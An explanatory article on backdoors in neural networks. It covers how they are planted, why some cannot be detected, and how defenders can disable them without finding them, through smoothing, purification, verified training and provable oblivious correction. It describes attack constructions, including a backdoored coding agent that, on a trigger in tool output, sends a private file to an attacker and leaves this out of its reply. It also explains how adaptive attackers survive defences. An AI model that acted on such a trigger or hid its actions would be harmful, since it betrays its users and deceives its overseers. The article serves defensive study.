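# Disabling possible backdoors in a neural network without finding them

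## What a backdoor is and why detection can fail

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on example data. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has hidden in a network and that appears only when the input has a secret feature, called the trigger. The trigger might be a sticker in a photograph, a phrase, a writing style or a date. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the network to do when the trigger is present. On all other inputs the network works normally, so its users have no obvious reason to suspect a backdoor.

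Backdoors are a practical concern because many organisations use models that somebody else trained. They pay a company to do the training or download a finished model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the recipient of a downloaded model cannot see how it was made and can judge it only by its weights. The recipient can search the model for a backdoor and reject the model if they find one. The alternative is neutralization, which is any step that stops a possible backdoor from working, whether or not anyone has found one.

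### Two examples

An early demonstration, *BadNets* (2017), used a network that detects and classifies traffic signs. One trigger was a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. The target behaviour was to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and the network did so for more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign in the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

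A backdoor can make a language model take harmful actions as well as mislabel inputs. A coding agent, for example, is a language model that reads files and runs commands on the user's computer. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to list the unfinished tasks in a project, and one of the code comments it reads contains a trigger. The agent lists the tasks but also runs a command that sends a private file to the attacker. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, built backdoors of this general kind. Their trigger sits in text that a tool, such as a file search, returns to the model. It makes the model write a correctly formed command, which the software around the model executes like any other. In their illustration, the agent's final reply mentions only the result of the search. The attack worked on up to 96.2% of triggered inputs.

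The attacker does not always have to send the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents with triggers such as the user's location (Reykjavik, for instance), a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal tone. An ordinary user could supply any of these triggers without knowing it.

### How to measure a backdoor

Three measures describe a backdoored model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. The false triggering rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which it does so. Clean performance is how well the model does its ordinary task on untriggered inputs. If f is the model, x an ordinary input and τ(x) the same input with the trigger added, then:

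- ASR = Pr[f(τ(x)) shows the target behaviour]
- false triggering rate = Pr[f(x) shows the target behaviour]

The ASR means little without the false triggering rate. A model that gives the attacker's output on every input has an ASR of 100% but no hidden condition. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports a model that gave the attacker's output on 30% of triggered inputs and 30% of untriggered ones, so it had learned nothing general about the trigger.

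Good performance on clean inputs is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a competent attacker preserves it. Planting the backdoor damaged the model's coding ability, so Syros and colleagues added a second round of training to repair it. Some of the resulting models scored higher than the clean original on standard benchmarks, which gives users a reason to choose the backdoored version.

### How a backdoor gets in

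There are three main routes.

- The attacker poisons the training data. They add or alter examples so that an otherwise honest training run links the trigger to the target behaviour.
- The trainer is malicious. Whoever runs the training can change the procedure itself, for instance by adding a hidden objective or by tampering with the random numbers from which training starts.
- The attacker edits the weights. They take a finished network and change some of its numbers directly, so they may not need any training data.

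Someone who downloads a finished model usually cannot tell which of these routes an attacker might have used. This matters because some of the theoretical results below apply to only one route.

### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

The usual check on a new model is to run it on held-out data and count the errors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy on past applications, but those tests will miss wrong behaviour on inputs that are rare in the data. The company could then charge each applicant to learn which small change to their form guarantees approval.

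If a fraction p of ordinary inputs contains the trigger by accident, the chance that m independent tests include at least one such input is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one of every ten million inputs, a tester who runs 100,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of encountering it. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 30 million inputs, and must also recognise the target behaviour when it appears.

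An attacker can make p far smaller than that. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simple trigger built from a checksum. The attacker divides an input's numbers into n groups. The network checks whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers, then compares the n results with a secret pattern of n bits. Any given input matches a randomly chosen pattern with probability 2^−n. With n = 40, that is about one in 1.1 trillion, so a million tests have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of finding a match. The attacker, who knows the pattern, can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group.

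Testers can do better than random sampling. A tool such as Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that pushes inputs of every kind into one class, and flags the model if that change is suspiciously small. Attackers have responded by designing backdoors that lack the traces these tools look for. Choudhary and colleagues ran three detectors of this type on their own backdoored image classifiers. The detectors' average advantage in telling backdoored models from clean ones was 0.12, on a scale where guessing scores 0. This result leaves open whether a better detector would succeed.

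### Two backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir settled that question for certain models in 2022. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the attacker's models from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The definition has a weaker form, where the tester can only query the model and see its answers (black-box), and a stronger form, where the tester also has all the weights (white-box).

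The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature checker to an existing classifier. The altered classifier reads each input as content w, a bit y, and a block σ with room for a signature. If σ is a valid signature of w and y together, the classifier gives the answer that y encodes. Otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. To use the backdoor, the attacker sets y to encode the answer they want, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into σ.

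To prove this, suppose a tester without the signing key found an input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. That input would have to contain a valid signature, so the tester would have forged one. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and practically all of cryptography depends on them.

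*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the signature checker is explicit in the weights, so someone who inspects them can easily discover it. That person still cannot feasibly produce an input that triggers it, even after seeing other people's triggered inputs.

The white-box construction hides the backdoor from an inspector who has every weight and all the training data. It applies to random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer. The trainer draws the weights of that layer at random and never adjusts them, and training sets only the output weights w_i. For an input x the network computes

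h(x) = sign( Σ w_i · cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) ),

where the g_i are the random weights, the b_i are random shifts and ⟨g_i, x⟩ is the inner product. An honest trainer draws each g_i from a Gaussian distribution, which Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* compares to a fuzzy ball in many dimensions. The malicious trainer draws from a distribution that looks the same from almost every angle but forms evenly spaced layers, like a stack of pancakes, along one secret direction. Because of the spacing, a small step along that direction flips the sign of every cosine at once, and the classification flips with them. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who verified every other step of the training would still receive a backdoored model.

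Telling the two distributions apart is called the continuous learning with errors problem. It is at least as hard as certain worst-case problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The assumption is that at least one of two such problems has no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer: estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector, or finding a full set of nearly shortest independent vectors. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattice problems, but it does not undermine this assumption. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack exploits the special algebraic structure of some lattices. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and the backdoor's security depends on problems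 about arbitrary lattices.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units (a common, simpler type of unit), under a different hardness assumption. Neither construction covers a deep network in which training adjusts all the layers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that the secret key in the lattice-based construction gives its holder no special power, because someone without it can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's own.

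Work published in 2026 goes further, but only under certain conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues prove undetectability for a large class of deep networks, as long as the first layer is random and frozen and the later layers roughly preserve distances. Their backdoor lets the trainer find pairs of distant inputs with nearly identical outputs, which is less powerful than being able to choose any output. Choudhary and colleagues cover standard pre-trained image classifiers, but their proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce such a copy. They conjecture that their own backdoor in modern image networks is undetectable, but do not prove it. A construction by Kalavasis and colleagues extends to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical,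 and it requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

No one has proved that backdoors in present-day language models are undetectable in practice, but a detector's failure to find one does not rule it out.

### A limit on what poisoned data can hide

Kaneko proves a result in the defender's favour for one of the three routes, where the attacker's secret condition enters training only through the labels of poisoned data. These labels mark which examples should produce the target behaviour. The attacker cannot also adjust the initial weights or the random numbers to fit the condition.

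The argument is that installing a condition by poisoning requires the model to learn it. Suppose an attacker uses labelled examples to train a model that responds to inputs meeting the condition and not to others. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and get a model that identifies triggered inputs about as accurately as the attacker's. Poisoning therefore cannot install a condition that no efficient procedure can learn.

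Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, an input was triggered if the number at one secret position was 512 or more. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished new triggered inputs from untriggered ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides' accuracy stayed at about 50%, which is chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

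The result concerns reconstructing the trigger condition and does not show that a defender can detect or remove a backdoor. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, but the recipient of an unknown model may have none. Kaneko tried to obtain some with Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for likely trigger strings. This worked reasonably well when the condition required up to eight particular strings to appear together, though it needed more examples, but most runs failed at ten. The search also started from the known target output, which a recipient would not normally have. The theorem does not cover attackers who tamper with the training randomness or edit the weights.

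### Removal without detection

Zamir suggested a way around the problem when he discussed the 2022 results with Quanta Magazine. He compared it to using hand sanitizer, which people can do without knowing that their hands are dirty. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) credit him with the analogy in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* and put it in terms of handwashing. People cannot see germs on their hands, but washing removes any that are there and is harmless otherwise.

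Several families of methods try to disable a backdoor in a neural network without finding it. Oblivious defences with provable guarantees query the suspect model on random inputs related to the real one and combine the outputs, which works when the true task has a suitable mathematical form. Randomized smoothing and input purification alter each input rather than the weights, so that the trigger no longer works. Pruning deletes parts of the network, and clean fine-tuning trains it further on trusted data, although Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors can withstand any amount of further gradient training. For language models, developers can use their existing safety training, or newer methods that sometimes plant a test backdoor to help remove an unknown one.

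## What must be shown to claim that any backdoor is disabled

An organisation that wants to use an untrusted model could claim that the model has no backdoor, or that any backdoor in it no longer works. These claims need different evidence.

| | "This model has no backdoor" | "Any backdoor in this model no longer works" |
|---|---|---|
| What the claim is about | The contents of the model | The effect of a procedure on the model or its inputs |
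| What would support it | A search that would have found any backdoor | Reasons to believe that the procedure disables every backdoor of a stated kind |
| What would refute it | Any backdoor, even one that nobody can use any more | A trigger that still works after the procedure |

No efficient search can support a claim that a model is free of the undetectable backdoors described above. A claim that any backdoor is disabled avoids this problem because it requires a proof about the disabling procedure, not about the particular model. In proofs published in 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the model is accurate on average, which the defender can check with random labelled examples. They also assume that the task has the suitable mathematical form mentioned above, which they take to be outside the attacker's control. They assume nothing else about the model, so the attacker can otherwise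 build it in any way.

### Why the defender cannot measure the result directly

A defender who knows the trigger can measure the ASR before and after the procedure. A defender who faces an unknown backdoor has no triggered inputs to test, so the claim has to cover a whole class of possible backdoors. Let f be the model, P(f) the system after the procedure (including any processing of inputs), and B the class of backdoors. The claim is then:

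ASR of P(f) under b ≤ ε, for every backdoor b in B,

where ε is the highest success rate the defender will accept.

Research papers usually report the ASR for a few known attacks. Even perfect results on all of them do not establish the inequality, because the attacker chooses b and can pick one unlike the standard tests. The defender needs either a theorem, which covers every member of B but only where its conditions hold, or an inference from known cases. Inference applies more widely, but the defender must argue that the unknown backdoor is similar to the tested ones. Statistics from planted test backdoors can strengthen that argument.

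### Five parts of the claim

The claim has five parts, and each needs its own evidence.

- Coverage: which backdoors the claim includes. A defender might cover every image patch below a certain size, for example, and say nothing about triggers that depend on style.
- Effect: what success rate remains. *Lethe* (2025) describes a method that merges a suspect language model with a clean one. It cut the ASR of one attack from 99.70% to 8.59%. If attempts succeed independently at that rate, an attacker who can make ten of them still has about a 59% chance of at least one success.
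- Use: whether the model keeps its clean performance.
- Durability: whether the backdoor stays disabled after later changes, such as fine-tuning for a new task.
- Harmlessness: whether the procedure adds a new backdoor or wakes an existing one. Merging, for example, could import a backdoor from the reference model. A tool that rewrites every request in formal English could activate a backdoor whose trigger is a formal tone.

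Disabling a backdoor can conflict with keeping the model useful. A model that gives the same answer to every input has no hidden behaviour left, but it is useless. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes a less extreme version of this problem in models that keep learning new tasks. Steps that preserve what the model has learned can also preserve the backdoor, while aggressive changes can damage legitimate knowledge.

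*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in image classifiers. PAM, an existing method, removed backdoors thoroughly but lost some accuracy on clean inputs. The study also tested whether removal lasted by trying to reactivate the backdoors. Only the study's own method came close to the results of an idealised removal. A low ASR immediately after the procedure is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor will stay disabled.

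### What the attacker knows about the defence

A defence can work against an attacker who is unaware of it and fail against an adaptive attacker, who designs the backdoor to survive it. The claim must therefore state what the attacker is assumed to know.

Randomized smoothing, for example, runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and combines the outputs. A parameter σ sets how far the noise spreads. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that if the trigger changes an input by much less than σ, the smoothed model gives nearly the same output with and without the trigger, however the attacker built the model. An attacker who does not know about the defence and uses a small trigger will therefore fail.

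The guarantee does not cover triggers that change the input by much more than the noise level σ, so an attacker who knows σ can choose such a trigger, provided nobody notices the change. Goldwasser and colleagues explain how error-correcting codes could make their signature-based backdoor survive the noise. The defender cannot keep raising σ, because more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

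Other defences have shown the same weakness in experiments. *ODPure* (2026) describes an input purification method for networks that locate objects in images. The method corrupts the input to disrupt the trigger, but a plain white patch has little texture to disrupt. In one test with such a patch, the ASR was still 62.3% after purification.

Some researchers specify the attacker's knowledge in detail. *GARD* (2026), which concerns models that link images with text, assumes that the attacker knows the defence's procedure, training objectives and settings. In one test, the defence still worked after the attacker had repeatedly applied it to a copy of the model during training and adjusted the backdoor to survive it. *Plato's Form* (2026) presents a language-model defence that uses a "prototype", an estimate of how backdoors appear in the weights. It considers an attacker who knows only the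 general strategy and one who also knows the exact prototype. Both try to strengthen the backdoor's signal in advance. Strengthening it by half reduced accuracy on clean inputs to 48.3%, which would probably alert users. The defence neutralized a milder increase.

These results are encouraging, but the people who designed each defence also designed the attacks on it. The results show that particular adaptive attacks failed, but a more determined attacker might find a better one.

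### Choosing a method

Some defences filter the training data or change the training procedure. A defender who receives a finished model cannot use these and must change the weights or the inputs instead. The options depend on what the defender has.

| What the defender has | Options | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Randomized smoothing, input purification, or an oblivious defence with a proof if the task has a suitable form | The backdoor stays in the model, so every input needs treatment |
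| Weights and some clean data | Pruning and clean fine-tuning | The backdoor may survive, or clean performance may fall |
| Weights, clean data and a larger computing budget | For language models, safety training or methods that use planted test backdoors | The unknown backdoor may respond differently from the known ones |
| Weights and a trusted reference model | Merging the two models | The reference model must be compatible and free of backdoors |
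| Data and computing power for a full training run | Training from scratch | High cost, and the data may contain poison |
| The trainer's cooperation from the start | Verified training | Limited scale, and the check must include the training randomness |

A defender who has the weights can also use any method that needs only query access. Defenders without the weights often lack clean data too. *SemPurify* (2026) describes a purification method for this situation and points out that some competing methods need clean examples from the same task to set their detection thresholds.

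### Training from scratch

A defender with enough data can always discard the suspect model and train a new one, so Goldwasser and colleagues consider a removal method useful only if it needs far fewer resources than training from scratch.

Retraining a large language model from scratch is usually too expensive. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that it is the only way to be certain of removing a known vulnerability, because fine-tuning sometimes just hides it better. They also note that very few organisations could repeat a leading model's training.

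Even a network trained from scratch may have a backdoor if its training data is poisoned. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) describes an attacker who makes small changes to training images and publishes them. The victim then trains a network from scratch on data that includes these images, and the attacker can later activate the backdoor with a visible patch. The attacker does not need to know the network's design or how the victim trains it. Language models face a similar risk because, according to Zingg and colleagues, a few poisoned documents are often enough and the datasets are too large for anyone to inspect thoroughly.

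Training from scratch therefore protects against a malicious trainer and against edited weights. It does not protect a defender who reuses poisoned data.

### Verified training

In verified training, the trainer provides evidence that the model came from a declared procedure and declared data. *OVIG* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model cannot establish this. There are four main ways to check the training process.

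The trainer can supply a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that shows a calculation is correct without revealing private information such as the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image network with about 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take about 2.8 years.

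Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving only how well the finished model scores on text an auditor selects. The trainer must commit to the weights before seeing the text, and so cannot adjust the model to suit the test. Liang and colleagues estimate proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for the main operations in models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. But a test score cannot rule out a rare trigger, and they warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of safety or origin. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more optimistic about verifying the training of the most advanced models.

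An auditor can also repeat the training and compare the results, but different types of graphics processor add numbers in different orders, and the resulting rounding errors make the two runs diverge. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) solved this by having the trainer record which way certain numbers were rounded, so that the auditor could round them the same way. They reproduced training exactly on three types of processor, for an image network with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. If the auditor's weights differ from the trainer's, the two can search their stored records for the step where the runs diverged. The client needs an auditor they trust who can afford to repeat the whole run.

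Spot checks take less computation. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, then replay a random 1% of the updates. For a language model with about 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. The method is better at catching repeated cheating than a single false update. If replay were the only safeguard, a trainer who falsified one update would escape 99% of the time, while one who falsified 300 would escape about 5%. A verifier can catch more cheating by replaying more updates. The resulting certificate shows which data the trainer used, but not whether that data was clean.

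Finally, the trainer can use trusted hardware, which produces a signed statement of what it ran. Zingg and colleagues report that this has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning. It also requires trusting whoever vouches for the hardware, typically the chip maker. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one processor can defeat the whole system.

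As of October 2026, Zingg and colleagues see no practical way for an outsider to verify that a published language model came from its published data and training procedure. Several methods for verifying this rely on records that the trainer must make during training, so the recipient of an existing model can't use them if the trainer didn't make those records.

### Verification must include the training randomness

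Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that verification must also cover the initial random numbers, because their backdoor for random Fourier feature networks changes only those numbers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turns the construction into working software but does not test whether further training or smoothing would disable the backdoor.

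*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same weakness in existing proofs of training: a trainer who chooses the random seed can bias the model and still prove that each step was correct. The paper proposes proving that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one. This works only for convex problems, where any local optimum is also the best overall, and training a deep network is generally not convex.

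Inspecting the random numbers afterwards does not solve the problem either. In the deep networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, the backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power would have little chance of telling them apart. The verification therefore has to control how the trainer obtains the numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to do this:

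- the verifier supplies the random numbers
- the trainer proves that they sampled the numbers correctly
- several servers generate the numbers together, using a protocol that is secure as long as at least one server is honest.

Liu and Sharma's verifier supplies the model's initial state, so the trainer does not control the starting weights. Zingg and colleagues note that an attacker can poison a model by manipulating which examples the training uses or their order, so the verifier must also check those choices.

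Proving that the training was done correctly takes much more work than the training itself, although Goldwasser and colleagues hope the technology will improve. They are more concerned that clients often pay for expertise as well as computing power. Verification can show that a trainer followed an agreed procedure, but a client who relies on the trainer to design that procedure may be unable to tell whether it is safe.

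## When removal can be proved

Oblivious defences that come with a proof use an idea from the 1980s, when theoretical computer scientists looked for ways to get correct answers from a program that is sometimes wrong. Some problems are random self-reducible, which means that a user can work out the answer for any input from the answers for several random inputs. If the program is right on most inputs, the user can get the right answer even for an input the program gets wrong, by querying random inputs instead.

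### Correcting a program that adds

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, so that results wrap around to 0 at n. P gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and makes three calls to P:

1. Compute x + u.
2. Compute y − u.
3. Add the two results. The u cancels out and leaves x + y.

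For example, let n = 100, x = 37, y = 58 and u = 80. The calls give 17, then 78, then 95, which is 37 + 58. The user repeats the process with a fresh u each time and takes the majority answer.

A run succeeds if all three calls are right. If the calls fail independently, each with probability 15%, a run fails with probability at most 1 − 0.85³, or 38.6%. If the runs are also independent of each other, the chance that the majority is wrong falls as follows.

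| Number of runs | Chance of a wrong majority (at most) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.6% |
| 11 | 21.6% |
| 25 | 12.1% |
| 101 | 1.0% |
| 301 | 0.003% |

A single run of the corrected program is less reliable than P is on average. But running the corrected program repeatedly improves its reliability on every input, whereas P fails every time on a bad input.

Fresh values of u make the runs independent. Treating the errors within a run as independent is an approximation, but a reasonable one when n is large and the errors are scattered at random. If they aren't independent, a run could fail up to 45% of the time. Taking the majority over more runs would still reduce the error, but it would be about 16% after 101 runs.

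An attacker would choose where the errors fall, and could make P wrong whenever the first number is 37. With n = 1,000, this affects only 0.1% of inputs, so an accuracy test might well miss it. Yet the call for 37 + u would fail in every run. A defence against backdoors therefore needs a stronger property: each query, taken on its own, must look like a random draw from the ordinary inputs, whichever input the attacker has targeted.

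### What a secure procedure must achieve

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor broadly, as any method by which an attacker selects a harmful model from the many that can reach the same average accuracy on a task. Their remedy, which they call canonicalization, replaces the attacker's selection with one that the attacker did not influence.

The defender first fixes a "canonical" distribution of clean models for the task, chosen independently of the suspect model. This could be the range of models that honest training would produce. A procedure is secure if it meets two conditions for every suspect model with an error of at most ε₀:

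- Accuracy: the output has an error of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.
- Security: the output is distributed almost exactly like a draw from the canonical distribution.

In the strictest version, "almost exactly" means that

| Pr[output has property A] − Pr[canonical model has property A] | ≤ μ(s)

for every property A. Here s is a security parameter that the defender can raise, and μ(s) shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in s. The largest such difference is the total variation distance. If it is one in a million, then any harmful outcome is at most one in a million more likely than it would be with a clean model.

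Suppose a tax office buys a model that screens returns for fraud, and the developer has secretly arranged for certain people's returns to pass. Under the definition, a secure procedure ensures that the developer's list has almost no effect on the answer. The screening may still be wrong about someone on the list, just as a model without a backdoor might be.

To be useful, the procedure must also take less computation than training from scratch. A global mitigator produces a clean model to replace the suspect one. A local mitigator takes one input and returns the answer that a clean model would give for it. Local mitigation can take much less computation, but it leaves the suspect model unchanged.

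### What the defender can test and what they must assume

The guarantee requires an accurate model and a suitable task. Accuracy is easier to test. By a standard bound, about 18,400 random labelled examples are enough to measure an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Measuring smaller error rates takes more examples.

Defenders can sometimes use data to check the structure of the task too. For example, they can test whether labels are close to a linear function, although these tests have assumptions of their own. In general, defenders have to assume the structure, and Goldwasser and colleagues treat this as their only security assumption. The assumption would fail if the attacker could also tamper with the labelled examples the defender uses for checking and correction.

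### Replacing the whole model

The global construction applies to functions of n inputs that each equal +1 or −1, where all 2^n combinations are equally likely. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities. A parity χ_S(x) is the product of the inputs in some subset S, and its weight is a Fourier coefficient. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is

maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

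A function is τ-heavy if each of its coefficients is either zero or at least τ in size. The majority of three is therefore ½-heavy. If the true labels are close to a τ-heavy function, the defender can build a clean model in four steps.

1. Run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the suspect model. By choosing its queries carefully, this algorithm finds the subsets with large coefficients without examining all 2^n of them. With high probability, the list contains every subset whose coefficient is at least 2τ/3 in size and none whose coefficient is below τ/2.
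2. Keep the list of subsets and discard everything else about the suspect model.
3. Estimate the coefficient of each listed subset from clean labelled examples (x, y), by averaging y · χ_S(x).
4. Add up the parities with their new coefficients. For yes-or-no labels, take the sign of the total.

The attacker can influence only the list, and the accuracy requirement removes that influence. Suppose the suspect model and the τ-heavy function h each have an average squared error of at most (τ/6)². Then each coefficient of the suspect model is within τ/3 of the matching coefficient of h. Every coefficient that is at least τ in h is at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, so the algorithm lists it. Every coefficient that is zero in h is at most τ/3 in the suspect model, so the algorithm leaves it out. All sufficiently accurate models, backdoored or not, therefore lead to the same list, and the coefficients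 then come from clean data.

Querying a model can be much faster than learning from random examples. This is true for functions whose parities each involve at most log₂ n inputs, which include decision trees of depth log₂ n and functions that depend on only log₂ n of the inputs. The usual method for learning these functions from random examples takes time that grows roughly like n^(log n), and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. A defender who can query an accurate model, even an untrusted one, needs only polynomial time because the defender can choose which inputs to ask about.

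However, the suspect model must be extremely accurate. For yes-or-no labels, the proof requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)², which is 0.17% for the majority of three. For the functions just described, τ is 2/n, so with n = 1,024 the limit is about one error in 38 million inputs. Confirming such a low rate would take a very large number of labelled examples.

A more careful proof could relax this only slightly. Deleting one coefficient of size τ adds only τ² to the average squared error, so an attacker allowed that much error can delete a coefficient, and the Goldreich–Levin algorithm will not find it. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that going beyond this limit would take new ideas, if it is possible at all.

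### Correcting one answer at a time

The local constructions apply to models that predict a number from n numerical features. In the simplest case, the labels are close to a linear function of the features. The defender wants an answer for an input x*, which the attacker may have chosen.

The method for addition, which picks a random point u and adds the model's answers for u and x* − u, does not work here because the position of x* − u depends on x*. That point may fall in an area that the attacker has corrupted or outside the range of valid inputs.

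Goldwasser and colleagues instead use two random points on a line through x*. They assume that ordinary inputs are spread uniformly over a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

1. Pick a random point x in the region.
2. Draw a line from x* through x to the edge of the region, and call its length t. Pick a random number v between 0 and 1, and place a point x′ on the line at distance t · v^(1/n) from x*.
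3. Query the model f at both points. If r and r′ are the distances of x and x′ from x*, extend the line through the two answers back to x*:

   estimate = (r · f(x′) − r′ · f(x)) / (r − r′).

4. Discard the pair if the points are too close together, which here means that r / |r − r′| exceeds 4n.
5. Repeat with new pairs and take the median of the estimates.

The formula in step 2 makes x′ a uniform random draw from the region, just as x is. Picking x′ evenly along the line would not achieve this, because nearly all of a high-dimensional region lies far from its centre. In 100 dimensions, a ball with half the radius of another has 2^−100 of its volume. If x* were the centre of the larger ball, a point picked evenly along the line would land in the smaller, inner ball half the time. The attacker could corrupt that inner ball without noticeable loss of accuracy.

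Randomized smoothing differs in this respect because it queries points near x*, where an attacker who has targeted x* can make all the answers wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a task has two features, a and b, and the true value is 10 + 4a − 2b. Inputs are spread over a disc of radius 1. The attacker has made the model output 0 at x* = (0.1, 0.2), where the true value is 10, but the model is accurate almost everywhere else. The defender draws five pairs of points.

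| Points x and x′ | Distances r and r′ | Model's answers | Estimate at x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) and (0.25, 0.4) | 0.5 and 0.25 | 10.4 and 10.2 | 10.0 |
| (−0.7, 0.2) and (−0.3, 0.2) | 0.8 and 0.4 | 6.8 and 8.4 | 10.0 |
| (0.1, −0.8) and (0.1, −0.3) | 1.0 and 0.5 | 12.0 and 11.0 | 10.0 |
| (0.7, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 and 0.3 | 12.4 and 0 | −12.4 |
| (0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.6) | 0.6 and 0.4 | 8.8 and 9.25 | 10.15 |

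For the first pair, the calculation is (0.5 × 10.2 − 0.25 × 10.4) / 0.25 = 10.0.

The fourth pair happens to include another point where the model is badly wrong. It outputs 0 when the true value is 11.2, which ruins the estimate. In the fifth pair, the model outputs 9.25 when the true value is 9.2.

The median of the five estimates is 10.0, the true value. Their average would have been 5.55, because a single bad estimate can move an average by any amount. The defender never queried x* and did not need to know that the model was wrong there.

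### How much accuracy the correction costs

In the fifth pair, an error of 0.05 in one answer became an error of 0.15 in the estimate. This effect grows with the number of features. In high dimensions, x and x′ usually lie close together compared with their distance from x*, so small errors become larger as the line extends back.

The formal guarantee requires the labels to be within δ/20n of a linear function, and the model's answers to be within δ/20n of the labels, on at least 99% of inputs. The corrected answer is then within δ of the linear function at every x*. With 320s pairs, the chance of failure is at most 4e^−s. For s = 10, each answer takes up to 6,400 queries and has at most a 0.02% chance of failure.

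The correction uses no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on n, the number of features. Learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n. But the model must be very precise. With 1,000 features, an answer correct to within 1 unit requires a model correct to within 1/20,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs.

The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the margin of δ. If a bank approves loans above a certain score, this choice could decide the outcome for applicants close to the cutoff. Rounding the answer to a grid with a random offset reduces this influence. With a grid spacing of 10δ, the attacker can change the chance of any given rounded answer by at most about 10 percentage points, but rounding adds up to 10δ of error.

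Goldwasser and colleagues also give an improved version for tasks where the noise in the true labels is random and symmetric. It compares the model's answers with clean labelled examples, estimates the bias the attacker introduced and subtracts it. The average answer at every x* then equals the true value, although the attacker can still affect how widely the answers vary. The gain is modest, since for very large n, errors grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n.

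### Polynomial functions

The same approach works when the labels are close to a polynomial of degree d. The defender picks d + 1 random points on a line through x*, fits a polynomial in one variable to the model's outputs at those points, and evaluates it at x*. They repeat this and take the median of the results. The correction again needs no labelled examples, while learning such a polynomial from scratch takes a number of examples that grows like n raised to a power proportional to d.

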